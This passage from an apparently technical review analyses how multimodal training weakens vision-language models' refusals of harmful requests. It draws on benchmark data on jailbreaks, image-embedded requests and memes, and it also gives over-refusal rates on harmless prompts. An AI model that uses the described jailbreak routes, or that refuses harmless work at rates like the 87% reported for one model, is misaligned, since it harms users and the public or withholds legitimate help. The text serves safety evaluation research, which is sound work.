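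Lee and colleagues give no result for Tulu 2 alone, so their results don't show how much of its original safety it kept. If Tulu 2 began with as many safe answers as Llama-2-chat, the finished model kept 39% of them. If half of Tulu 2's answers were already unsafe, the finished model kept 71% of the safe ones, a larger share than Llama-2-chat kept. Ivison and colleagues found that Tulu 2 produced hateful text more often than Llama-2-chat, so it is plausible that Tulu 2 started with fewer safe answers, but their test did not use harmful requests of this kind.

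### Plain requests and jailbreaks

The text figures combine SORRY-Bench with a second test, WildJailbreak. This test draws on tactics real users have tried to get past a model's refusals, such as placing a harmful request inside a story.

| Unsafe answers | Llama-2-chat | Llama-2-chat after multimodal training | Safe answers retained | Tulu 2 after multimodal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 6.5% | 26.2% | 79% | 36.9% |
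| WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% | 47% | 68.3% |
| Reported average | 10.4% | 54.4% | 51% | 64.7% |

The reported average is much closer to the WildJailbreak result. The figures fit a weight of about 88% on WildJailbreak and 12% on SORRY-Bench, as would happen if the team pooled all the requests and WildJailbreak supplied seven to eight times as many. With equal weights, Llama-2-chat's unsafe answers would rise from 8.7% to 42.2% during training, and it would keep 63% of its safe answers, compared with 51% under the reported average.

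The claim that Llama-2-chat lost half of its safety is mostly about jailbreaks. On SORRY-Bench, unsafe answers became four times as common, which is a serious decline, but the finished model still answered nearly three quarters of the requests safely. A user who simply typed a harmful request would usually not get a harmful answer.

The choice of weights has little effect on the comparison between Llama-2-chat and Tulu 2. The finished models were 10.7 points apart on SORRY-Bench and 10.2 on WildJailbreak. With about 440 requests, the SORRY-Bench difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were selected.

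Lee and colleagues report only an average for Vicuna, which could hide a real difference between backbones. Xie and colleagues found that Vicuna 7B fulfilled 35% of plain SORRY-Bench requests. If its unsafe-response rate on SORRY-Bench was also 35% in Lee's test, its rate on WildJailbreak must have been about 9% to give the 11.6% average. Vicuna would then have started out much less safe than Llama-2-chat on plain requests and slightly safer on jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so Vicuna's SORRY-Bench rate in Lee's test could well have been lower.

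Vicuna's starting figure of 11.6% is surprisingly low for a test dominated by jailbreaks, since role-play alone raised the share of requests it fulfilled to 54% in Xie's study. Llama Guard may be more lenient than Xie's judge, because an answer can help with a request without containing anything the classifier considers harmful. But leniency can explain only part of the difference, because Llama Guard marked 58.7% of answers unsafe after multimodal training. If the starting figure is too low for some other reason, Vicuna's safety declined less in training than the table suggests.

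### The same backbones with images

The team used three tests with images. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with related pictures. FigStep puts the harmful request into the picture as text. SIUO combines a picture and a question that seem harmless separately but together call for a cautious answer.

| Unsafe answers | Llama-2-chat | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| SIUO | 96.0% | 91.0% |
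| FigStep | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| Reported average | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Vicuna averaged 97.3%, with no separate results. On images, Llama-2-chat keeps almost none of the advantage it had on text. The model built on Tulu 2 was the least safe on text but gave the fewest unsafe answers to images, though the difference is too small to matter. In one published example, a user shows the Llama-2-chat model a picture of money and receives step-by-step instructions for counterfeiting it.

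These results cannot be used to calculate retention, because the backbones could not be tested this way before they had an adapter. The results are also so close to 100% that they would hide most differences between backbones.

The judge, Llama Guard, adds some uncertainty because Lee and colleagues gave it only the text of the prompt and answer, while much of the harm in SIUO and FigStep lies in the picture. A judge that cannot see the picture would probably miss some unsafe answers, so rates above 90% are surprising. Even so, the evidence gives developers no reason to expect Llama-2-chat to protect an assistant better than Vicuna against such requests.

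### Over-refusal changed differently

Unsafe answers increased by similar amounts in the Llama-2-chat and Vicuna models, but refusals of harmless requests fell more in Llama-2-chat. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, Vicuna's refusal rate was 27.3% before multimodal training and 25.3% after. Llama-2-chat's fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, although the 68.0% figure is doubtful and the true rate may have been about 32%. The Tulu 2 model refused 14.4%.

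Vicuna continued to refuse harmless requests at nearly the old rate but gave unsafe answers to far more harmful ones. Counting safe answers as refusals gives a rough estimate of discrimination, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Vicuna's fell from about 1.8 to 0.4. For Llama-2-chat, the result depends on which starting figure is right. If it is 68.0%, discrimination hardly changed, from 0.8 to 0.7, and the model mainly became more willing to answer everything. If it is 32%, discrimination fell from 1.7 to 0.7, a loss much more like Vicuna's.

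These estimates mix two judges and two sets of requests, so small differences between them mean little.

### Figures that repeat or conflict

Two sets of results in the paper raise doubts about the comparison between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. The table shows both sets side by side, with the average score on three tests of visual ability in the final column.

| Model, as the paper labels it | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, images | Over-refusal | Visual ability |
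|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat model, main results | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-2-chat model, full fine-tuning in the layer-freezing experiment | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| Vicuna model trained by the team | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Released LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |

The last two rows are identical, though Lee and colleagues describe one as a model they trained from Vicuna and the other as the public LLaVA-1.5. Two training runs would be very unlikely to agree on all four figures to the first decimal place. The team may have used the released model instead of its own, or copied one row into the other by mistake. If the row belongs to the released model, the models compared differ in more than their backbone, because the LLaVA developers trained on unfiltered data and used twice as many examples per update.

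The second row is the reference case from an experiment in which the team froze some of the backbone's layers to see whether this would protect its safety. The reference case was fully fine-tuned, with no layers frozen, so it should match the Llama-2-chat model in the main results. It does match in visual ability, but its three safety figures are almost the same as those of the Vicuna model. The row could come from a second training run or a different evaluation, or someone could have entered the wrong numbers.

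If 58.6% is the correct figure for Llama-2-chat, the model kept 46% of its safe answers, and its advantage shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.1 over Vicuna and from 10.3 points to 6.1 over Tulu 2. If the row records a second run, repeating the training changed the result by 4.2 points, about as much as the original gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. Either way, the finding that Llama-2-chat produced a slightly safer assistant than Vicuna is unreliable.

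One of the averages also looks wrong. For a version of the Tulu 2 model with added safety training, the paper reports unsafe-response rates of 4.6% on SORRY-Bench and 25.4% on WildJailbreak. With the weights that fit the other rows, these should average about 23%, but the paper gives 19.5%.

Whichever row is right, unsafe answers rose sharply, from about one request in ten for the backbone to more than half for the assistant built from it.

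### Newer backbones

Researchers have run matched experiments on newer language models, but the published ones that are easy to find don't report refusals. No known comparison of Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral backbones under one recipe reports how often the finished models refuse.

*LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of backbones. It puts five language models through the two LLaVA-1.5 training stages with the same settings: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 2 in 2B and 9B sizes, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini. It then evaluates them on nine benchmarks of visual question answering, perception and reasoning, none of which tests refusals.

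Two of their models, Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek version, would be especially useful to compare. They have the same architecture and share most of their training, so a difference in refusals between the finished assistants would point to the later tuning. On visual tasks, the two scored about the same on GQA, which asks about the contents of scenes (63.6% and 63.0%), but far apart on the English version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test (72.4% and 61.3%).

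Cocchi and colleagues have released their trained models, as have Karamcheti and colleagues, who included the ones with known racist behaviour. Other researchers could therefore measure refusals in both collections without training anything. The tests also take little computing time. Lee and colleagues report that a run of their safety benchmark took about one minute on four A100 processors.

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, came closer to the question by replacing only the backbone of LLaVA-1.5. They used Llama-2-chat 7B in one model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the other, and measured how well each followed instructions about the form of an answer. In a typical item, the model reads a film review and must reply with a single specified word. The word may be natural ("positive" for a good review), arbitrary ("foo")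 or the opposite of the expected one ("negative" for a good review). A model that ignores the instruction and gives the expected answer will fail the last kind.

Multimodal training reduced this ability. In one example, Llama-2-chat answers "positive", as instructed, but the vision-language model built on it writes a full sentence saying the sentiment is positive. The team also measured recall, the share of the words in the correct label that appear anywhere in the answer. After training on the standard LLaVA conversations about images, recall was 49.9% with Llama-2-chat and 66.9% with Llama 3.1. When the team added 5,000 examples with explicit formatting instructions, about 3% of the mixture, recall rose to 59.8% with Llama-2-chat and 67.4% with Llama 3.1.

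The same training can thus leave two backbones with quite different levels of a behaviour they learned from earlier tuning, and a small addition to the data can help one much more than the other. Refusals might or might not follow the same pattern, since refusing a harmful request means not following an instruction. Shiono and colleagues did not test this. Their models would suit such a test well because the image conversations they were trained on do not include the ShareGPT text conversations, so any refusals in the finished models would be more likely to come from the backbone.

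*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) pairs harmful requests with internet memes and tests several released LLaVA models, including two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6, one built on Vicuna and the other on Mistral. This comparison is less controlled because the developers may also have changed other parts of the training.

| Model | Refused, harmful requests | Harmful answers, harmful requests | Refused, harmless requests |
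|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, Vicuna | 11.3% | 66.4% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, Mistral | 16.1% | 68.5% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B, Vicuna | 20.4% | 55.1% | 0.4% |

The Mistral model refused more often than the Vicuna model of the same size, but it also gave harmful answers slightly more often. This is possible because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. If no answer counts as both, these answers made up 22% of the Vicuna model's output and 15% of the Mistral model's. The Mistral model also completed more of the harmful tasks, 59.8% against 46.2%, so it seems to have given fewer vague or irrelevant replies.

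On text alone, the order of the backbones was reversed. In Xie's comparison, Mistral 7B Instruct refused only about half as many unsafe requests as Vicuna 7B. The two tests use different requests and judges, so the reversal does not prove that Vicuna lost more of its tendency to refuse during training. Backbone size made a bigger difference than family. Moving from the 7B to the 13B Vicuna raised the refusal rate by 9 points and lowered the rate of harmful answers by 11.

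## Released models compared with their own backbones on text

Without training any models, a tester can check whether text refusals survived multimodal training by giving the same harmful text to a released vision-language model and to the language model it was directly built from. Any difference in refusals comes from the vision-language model's changed weights or from how the tester formats the conversation.

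Zong and colleagues ran this check on three pairs. LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B are built on the Vicuna v1.5 models of the same sizes, and MiniGPT-v2, another open assistant, is built on Llama-2-chat 7B. The team set the temperature to zero, so that each model always picked its most probable next token, and detected refusals by phrase matching.

### Retention on AdvBench and XSTest

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse, and the retention calculated from those shares. For example, retention for Vicuna 7B on AdvBench is (100 − 6.45) ÷ (100 − 3.28) = 97%.

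| Backbone and assistant | Test | Not refused, backbone | Not refused, assistant | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | AdvBench | 3.28% | 6.45% | 97% |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | AdvBench | 0.38% | 2.12% | 98% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0.00% | 19.04% | 81% |
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | XSTest, harmful | 9.5% | 26.5% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | XSTest, harmful | 5.5% | 10.0% | 95% |
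| Llama-2-chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | XSTest, harmful | 3.0% | 16.5% | 86% |

Every assistant refused less often than its backbone on both tests, so the premise that multimodal training leaves text refusals intact is false for these models. But the assistants kept most of their refusals. The lowest refusal rate after multimodal training was 73.5%, for LLaVA-1.5 7B on XSTest.

The ranking of the backbones changes with the test. Vicuna 13B has the highest retention on both, but Vicuna 7B is well ahead of Llama-2-chat on AdvBench and slightly behind it on XSTest. A developer choosing between the two finished 7B assistants by refusal rate would pick a different one depending on the test. LLaVA-1.5 7B's refusal rate is 12.6 points higher than MiniGPT-v2's on AdvBench and 10 points lower on XSTest. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, which are about 4 and 8 points. The 5-point difference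 in retention on XSTest is within its margin of error, so only the reversal in final refusal rates is well established.

The form of the requests may explain the reversal. AdvBench consists of instructions, while XSTest has short questions, such as how to shoot a person. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on hundreds of thousands of short questions with direct answers, which may have made it more likely to answer a harmful question than to carry out a harmful instruction. Zong's team did not test this explanation.

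Some of the changes involve very few answers. The AdvBench percentages for the 13B pair and for MiniGPT-v2 correspond to whole numbers out of 520 requests. Vicuna 13B failed to refuse 2 requests and LLaVA-1.5 13B failed to refuse 11, so a more than fivefold increase comes from only nine more answers. The change was larger for MiniGPT-v2, which failed to refuse 99 requests, while its backbone refused all 520.

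Vicuna 13B answered 11 of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, and the vision-language model trained from it answered 20. The increase is clearly statistically significant if the trained model answered the same 11 prompts plus nine more, but not if the two models answered entirely different prompts.

Under adversarial pressure, the assistant built on Llama-2-chat stayed far more resistant than either of the assistants built on Vicuna.

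### A second judge and a second measurement

Multimodal training can change how a model words its refusals, and a phrase matcher would count the reworded refusals as lost. As a cross-check, Zong and colleagues had Llama Guard classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Here the last column in each group is the share of safe answers that the assistant kept.

| Assistant | Unsafe on AdvBench, before and after | Safe answers retained | Unsafe on XSTest, before and after | Safe answers retained |
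|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.5%, 6.9% | 95% | 1.5%, 11.0% | 90% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.2%, 0.4% | 100% | 1.0%, 1.0% | 100% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.1%, 12.5% | 89% | 2.0%, 6.5% | 95% |

The order of the two 7B backbones reverses again, so the reversal does not depend on the phrase list. But the loss in the 13B assistant almost disappears. The extra answers without a refusal phrase may have been harmless, or Llama Guard may have missed the harm in them, as it did at least once when it rated this model's fake product review as safe.

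The judges also gave different results for Llama-2-chat before training. The phrase matcher found a refusal in every AdvBench answer, while Llama Guard marked 11 of the 520 answers (2.1%) unsafe. Some of these may be mixed answers, or Llama Guard may have marked refusals unsafe because they discuss the harm.

The small AdvBench loss in LLaVA-1.5 7B is uncertain. *ETA* (2024), which proposes a way to make assistants safer as they generate answers, repeated the measurement with the same phrase-matching settings. The 7B assistant failed to refuse 4.23% of the requests and the 13B assistant 1.73%, both lower than in Zong's study. At 4.23%, LLaVA-1.5 7B keeps 99% of Vicuna's refusals and answers about five more requests than Vicuna does, a difference that could easily be chance. *ETA* has no matching figure for Vicuna, so this calculation combines results from two groups. The larger loss on XSTest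 is much harder to attribute to chance, because LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 53 of the 200 harmful prompts and Vicuna answered 19.

### The assistants became readier to answer everything

All three assistants also refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. The table shows the results of applying the signal detection formulas to both sets of prompts. A higher threshold means the model refuses less readily.

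| Model | Refused, harmful | Refused, harmless | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | +0.36 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.5% | 24.8% | 2.28 | −0.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.0% | 14.8% | 2.33 | −0.12 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 97.0% | 31.6% | 2.36 | −0.70 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.5% | 11.2% | 2.19 | +0.12 |

Discrimination hardly changed in any pair. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so the small drop from Llama-2-chat to MiniGPT-v2 could be due to chance. The threshold rose in all three pairs, most in MiniGPT-v2 and least in LLaVA-1.5 13B. On these prompts, the assistants could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as their backbones, but they answered more of both. Zong and colleagues describe the same pattern as a greater tendency to accept instructions whether or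 not they are harmful.

LLaVA-1.5 7B refuses harmful prompts 17 percentage points less often than Vicuna, but it also wrongly refuses harmless ones 17 points less often. A developer who found Vicuna too cautious might accept fewer refusals of harmful prompts in return for fewer wrong refusals.

Different types of requests may explain why this result seems to conflict with Lee's experiment, in which Vicuna's estimated discrimination fell from about 1.8 to 0.4. Most of the harmful requests in that estimate were jailbreaks, while XSTest's requests are worded plainly. Multimodal training may make a model much worse at recognizing disguised harmful requests but leave it able to recognize plain ones.

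The loss of refusals did not match the loss of general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 12 points lower than Vicuna (36.5% against 48.6%), and LLaVA-1.5 13B scored about 10 points lower than its backbone. MiniGPT-v2 scored only 4 points lower than Llama-2-chat, yet its threshold moved the furthest. So a developer can't infer from a good score on a knowledge test that a model has kept its backbone's refusals.

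### Other differences between the pairs

MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 differ in much more than their backbones, so the results do not show that Llama-2-chat is worse than Vicuna at keeping its refusals on AdvBench.

LLaVA-1.5's adapter is a two-layer network. Zong's team lists MiniGPT-v2's adapter as a Q-Former, a larger module that compresses the image features into a short sequence.

**Training data.** Both assistants were trained partly on text without images. LLaVA-1.5 used ShareGPT conversations, which include ChatGPT's refusals, so it may have relearned some refusals during multimodal training. MiniGPT-v2 used Unnatural Instructions, a collection of tasks and answers written by a language model, and had no comparable source of ChatGPT conversations.

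The LLaVA developers updated all of the backbone's weights, while the MiniGPT-v2 developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained with LoRA refused less than versions with all weights updated, so LoRA may account for part of MiniGPT-v2's drop in refusals, even though it seems the gentler method.

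The testers gave models without a default system prompt a sentence describing a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant. If Llama-2-chat had Meta's safety prompt and MiniGPT-v2 did not, the two models received different text around the same request. The safety prompt alone probably matters little for plainly harmful requests, since the 70B Llama-2-chat refused all of XSTest's harmful prompts without it. The markers around the user's message could matter more, since leaving them out changed results by up to 30 points in Xie's tests, more than MiniGPT-v2's 19-point loss on AdvBench. Running Llama-2-chat in MiniGPT-v2's conversation format would show how much of that loss comes from the format.

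These differences are a good reason to give more weight to the matched training by Lee and colleagues, in which the Llama-2-chat and Vicuna models lost similar shares of their safe answers.

The two LLaVA pairs are much easier to compare with each other because they share an adapter design, training data, training method and conversation format, and their backbones are two sizes of the same model. On XSTest, the 13B assistant kept 95% of its backbone's refusals and the 7B assistant kept 81%, a difference too large to attribute to random error. The 13B backbone also had more refusals to begin with. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a general rule.

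### Vicuna, Qwen and InternLM with human labels

Pantazopoulos and colleagues avoided the problems of automatic judges by labelling every answer themselves. They compared three vision-language models with one chat model each: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked each model 40 questions, five on each of eight topics that OpenAI's usage rules restricted. They also asked each question with four jailbreak prompts, for another 160 queries.

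The labels separate refusals from neutral and harmful answers. A neutral answer neither refuses nor helps with anything harmful. For example, a model asked how to screen job candidates by race might instead explain how to prevent discrimination. The team removed 38 of the 1,800 answers because they were incoherent or only repeated the question.

On the plain questions, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 6 percentage points more often than Vicuna. For example, it listed methods in response to the fake-news question that Vicuna declined. With the jailbreak prompts, the gap grew to 27.5 points. The Qwen and InternLM assistants also gave more harmful answers than the chat models paired with them, though both pairs gave fewer harmful answers than the LLaVA pair.

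The 6-point increase is weak evidence by itself. With 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 points, so the increase amounts to two or three answers per set of questions. The margin of error is more than 10 points unless harmful answers were rare. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The annotators checked their agreement on 100 answers and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Some disagreement is natural because the topics include political campaigning and legal or medical advice as well as fraud and violence.

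The assistants always received an image and the backbones never did, so the comparison is also not purely about text. One condition used a plain white image to simulate text-only input. The other used the image from LLaVA's training data that best matched the question, as measured by CLIP. The assistants gave more harmful answers to plain questions with a matching image than with a blank one, while the reverse was true for jailbreak prompts.

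Testing a model with a white image is a poor substitute for testing it with no image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on filtered data refused 61.8% of harmful requests as text but only 29.3% with a white image attached. The image alone can change LLaVA's refusals by far more than the 6 points that separated it from Vicuna, so Pantazopoulos's study shows that an assistant in ordinary use can be less safe than its underlying language model, but not how much of the difference comes from training.

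Another problem with the Qwen result is that Qwen-Chat may not be Qwen-VL-Chat's direct parent. The InternLM pair is a better test of a backbone with safety training, but InternLM's developers disclosed little about that training or about the safety content of the multimodal data. The researchers therefore had to assume that the multimodal stage added no new safeguards.

### Newer families have only final refusal rates

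No known study gives the same harmful text to a vision-language model built on Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Gemma and to the exact language model it was built from. The nearest work on Llama 3, *Locate-then-Merge* (2025), tested language ability instead. It compared Llama 3 and Mistral before and after multimodal training. Both models became less accurate on most of the tests, with particularly large drops on school mathematics and science questions. The MMLU results from LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 are a reason not to treat such drops as a measure of lost refusals.

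Researchers have measured how often newer assistants refuse text requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* used OR-Bench, which includes 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* used 472 harmful requests from two other datasets. The figures below are for text alone, and any optional reasoning mode was off in the OR-Bench tests.

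| Assistant | Refused, harmful (OR-Bench) | Refused, harmless (OR-Bench) | Discrimination (OR-Bench) | Refused, harmful (472 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.53 | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% | 50.3% | 1.86 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1% | 40.6% | 2.12 | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2% | 87.4% | 1.25 | 99.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% | 31.5% | 2.16 | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% | 4.5% | 2.42 | – |
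| Pixtral 12B | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.76 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, filtered data | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | – |

The two studies used different requests and judges, but their results for harmful requests differ by less than 5 points on every model they both tested. The final refusal rates of these assistants are therefore fairly well established. There is less evidence for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama. *MMAligner* (2026), which proposes a method for restoring refusals, reports text-only refusal rates of 82% for a Qwen2.5-VL model and 76% for a Llama vision model.

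Retention is the released model's refusal rate divided by its backbone's. The backbone can't refuse more than 100% of requests, so retention is at least the released model's own refusal rate. On OR-Bench's harmful requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's retention must be at least 97%, whatever its backbone was. The minimum for Pixtral is 48%, which is too low to be informative.

Even the high Qwen figure does not prove that the model kept any of its backbone's refusals, because developers can add safety training during or after the multimodal stage. Separating inherited refusals from new ones would require the checkpoint from which multimodal training began and, ideally, another from before any later safety training.

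The newer assistants also look less uniformly successful when the harmless requests are considered. Qwen3.5-9B refused almevery harmful request but also 87% of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 refused about a quarter fewer harmful requests than Qwen3.5-9B but distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better. LLaVA-1.5's low rate on this test is another reason for caution about AdvBench. The same filtered version refused 94% of the AdvBench requests in Zong's study, against 62% here.

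A future comparison would also have to control for reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Turning this mode on lowered InternVL3.5-8B's refusals of harmful text from 95.4% to 76.8%, without any change to its weights. That drop is about as large as the one from Llama-2-chat to MiniGPT-v2 on AdvBench. If a tester ran the backbone without reasoning and the vision-language model with it, the difference could look like damage from multimodal training.

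Llama 3.2 90B Vision would be a good first model to compare with its backbone, which *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies as a Llama 3.1 text model. Its cross-attention adapter adds layers that feed image features into the backbone, so developers can leave the language model's own weights unchanged. If they do, its refusals on text should be exactly the same as the backbone's, and running both models on the same requests in the same format would confirm this.

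The comparison may not be possible for some recent models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* classes Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as adapted from existing language models, but lists Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B as natively multimodal. A model trained on images and text together from the start has no earlier text-only version whose refusals can be compared with its own.

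## What remains of each backbone's refusals when an image is attached

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 kept most of their backbones' refusals when testers sent them only text. But people usually choose a vision-language model to show it pictures, so the third premise, that refusals learned on text still occur when the user attaches an image, matters more in practice. The share of refusals kept is the finished model's refusal rate with an image divided by its refusal rate on text alone.

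### The same requests as text and as images

*MMAligner* made this comparison with 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. Each request has a text-only version and a version that combines text with a picture, which can carry part of the meaning. The paper tested four open models and two closed ones. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6.

| Model | Language backbone | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Points lost | Share kept |
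|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Mistral | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5 | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | not public | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not public | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 | 68% |

With an image attached, the two LLaVA models lost nearly all their refusals, while the two newer models, Qwen and Llama 3.2 Vision, kept more than half. LLaVA-1.5 went from 404 refusals to 6, and LLaVA-NeXT went from 295 to 39. Llama 3.2 Vision went from 741 to 479, keeping 65%. Qwen kept 61%, and the gap between the two is within the margin of error. The open models' losses were more similar in points, ranging from 26 to 41. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision lost almost the same number of points, but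 LLaVA-NeXT kept a much smaller share because it refused few requests to begin with.

The newer models may have kept more of their refusals because of their backbones, their later post-training, or both. The text column describes the finished assistants after multimodal training, so it doesn't isolate the backbones' refusals. Alibaba and Meta also gave Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision their own post-training, and Qwen2.5-VL probably started from a base model that had not been trained to refuse.

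### Did the models understand the picture requests?

A model might refuse less often only because it misses the harmful meaning of a picture. *MMAligner* reports two checks meant to rule this out. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged that the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent in 97% and 98% of pairs, respectively. In the second, GPT-5.4-mini judged that between 83% and 98% of the answers that were not refusals, depending on the model, at least partly addressed the harmful request.

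The second check probably covered only some of the answers. LLaVA-NeXT's results are exactly 25%, 68.75% and 6.25%, which are possible with 16 answers, or a multiple of 16, but not with the 933 requests it failed to refuse. The other models' percentages also fit samples much smaller than the full sets. The check still makes it unlikely that misunderstanding explains most of the loss.

Models sometimes give a safe answer only because they misunderstood the prompt, which can make them look safer than they are. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test with 400 prompts that combine text and images, counts these "safe by accident" answers separately. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of equivalent prompts in text. Its accidentally safe answers also rose, from 2.3% on text to 9.0% with images. Its other safe answers fell from 95.2% to 83.7%, a larger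 drop than the rise in unsafe answers suggests. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in both forms.

A model that stops refusing when an image is attached does not necessarily give a harmful answer. In *MMAligner*'s tests of its own defence, Qwen2.5-VL without the defence refused only 36.5% of the image requests, but a version of Llama Guard that can read images rated 86.0% of its answers harmless. By these two measures, about half its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Llama 3.2 Vision gave harmful answers to about 10% of the requests, Qwen2.5-VL to 14%, LLaVA-NeXT to 28% and LLaVA-1.5 to 39%.

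The refusal rates in those tests conflict with the main results in the table above. The team used 200 of the 972 pairs to train the defence and tested on the other 772. On these, the undefended LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.39% of image requests, LLaVA-NeXT 29.15%, Qwen2.5-VL 36.53% and Llama 3.2 Vision 61.25%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore refused about 196 of the 772 requests, but only 6 of the full 972 in the table, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same answers. A different judge or a different type of picture could explain the discrepancy.

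The share of text refusals that each model keeps depends heavily on which set of image refusal rates is used. Dividing the second set by the original text rates gives 61% for LLaVA-1.5, 96% for the Mistral-based LLaVA-NeXT, 45% for Qwen2.5-VL and 80% for Llama 3.2 Vision. In both sets, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision refuse more image requests than either LLaVA model. That ranking is much more reliable than the exact shares.

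### Vicuna and Mistral with memes

The meme study, *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, allows a closer comparison of backbones because it also tested each harmful request without the meme. These include requests for scam emails and fake news. The table shows ten of the fourteen models.

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with meme | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Vicuna | 55.9% | 9.6% | 46.3 | 17% |
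| LLaVA-1.5 13B, Vicuna | 55.2% | 12.3% | 42.9 | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, Vicuna | 50.0% | 11.3% | 38.7 | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B, Vicuna | 45.5% | 20.4% | 25.2 | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, Mistral | 28.4% | 16.1% | 12.3 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 62.0% | 17.5% | 44.5 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.8% | 39.1% | 35.7 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 90.2% | 79.5% | 10.7 | 88% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 81.9% | 58.3% | 23.6 | 71% |
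| InternVL2.5 38B | 82.5% | 68.4% | 14.2 | 83% |

When requests contain only text, the two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6 differ in refusals much as their backbones do. The Vicuna version refused 50% of the requests and the Mistral version 28%. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, which used a different set of requests, Vicuna itself refused 65% and Mistral 33%. A developer who chose Vicuna over Mistral would therefore have got more refusals, as long as users sent only text.

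Attaching a meme reverses the order of the two backbones' refusal rates and nearly eliminates Vicuna's advantage in harmful answers. On text alone, the Vicuna version gave harmful answers to 35.8% of the requests and the Mistral version to 56.4%. With memes, Vicuna's lead shrank from about 21 points to 2.

*MMAligner* reports the same reversal in its main results. Its Vicuna-based model refused more text requests than its Mistral-based one (42% against 30%) but fewer image requests (0.6% against 4.0%). The two models come from different LLaVA generations, so this comparison is less controlled. Lee and colleagues also found that the differences between backbones on text nearly disappeared with images.

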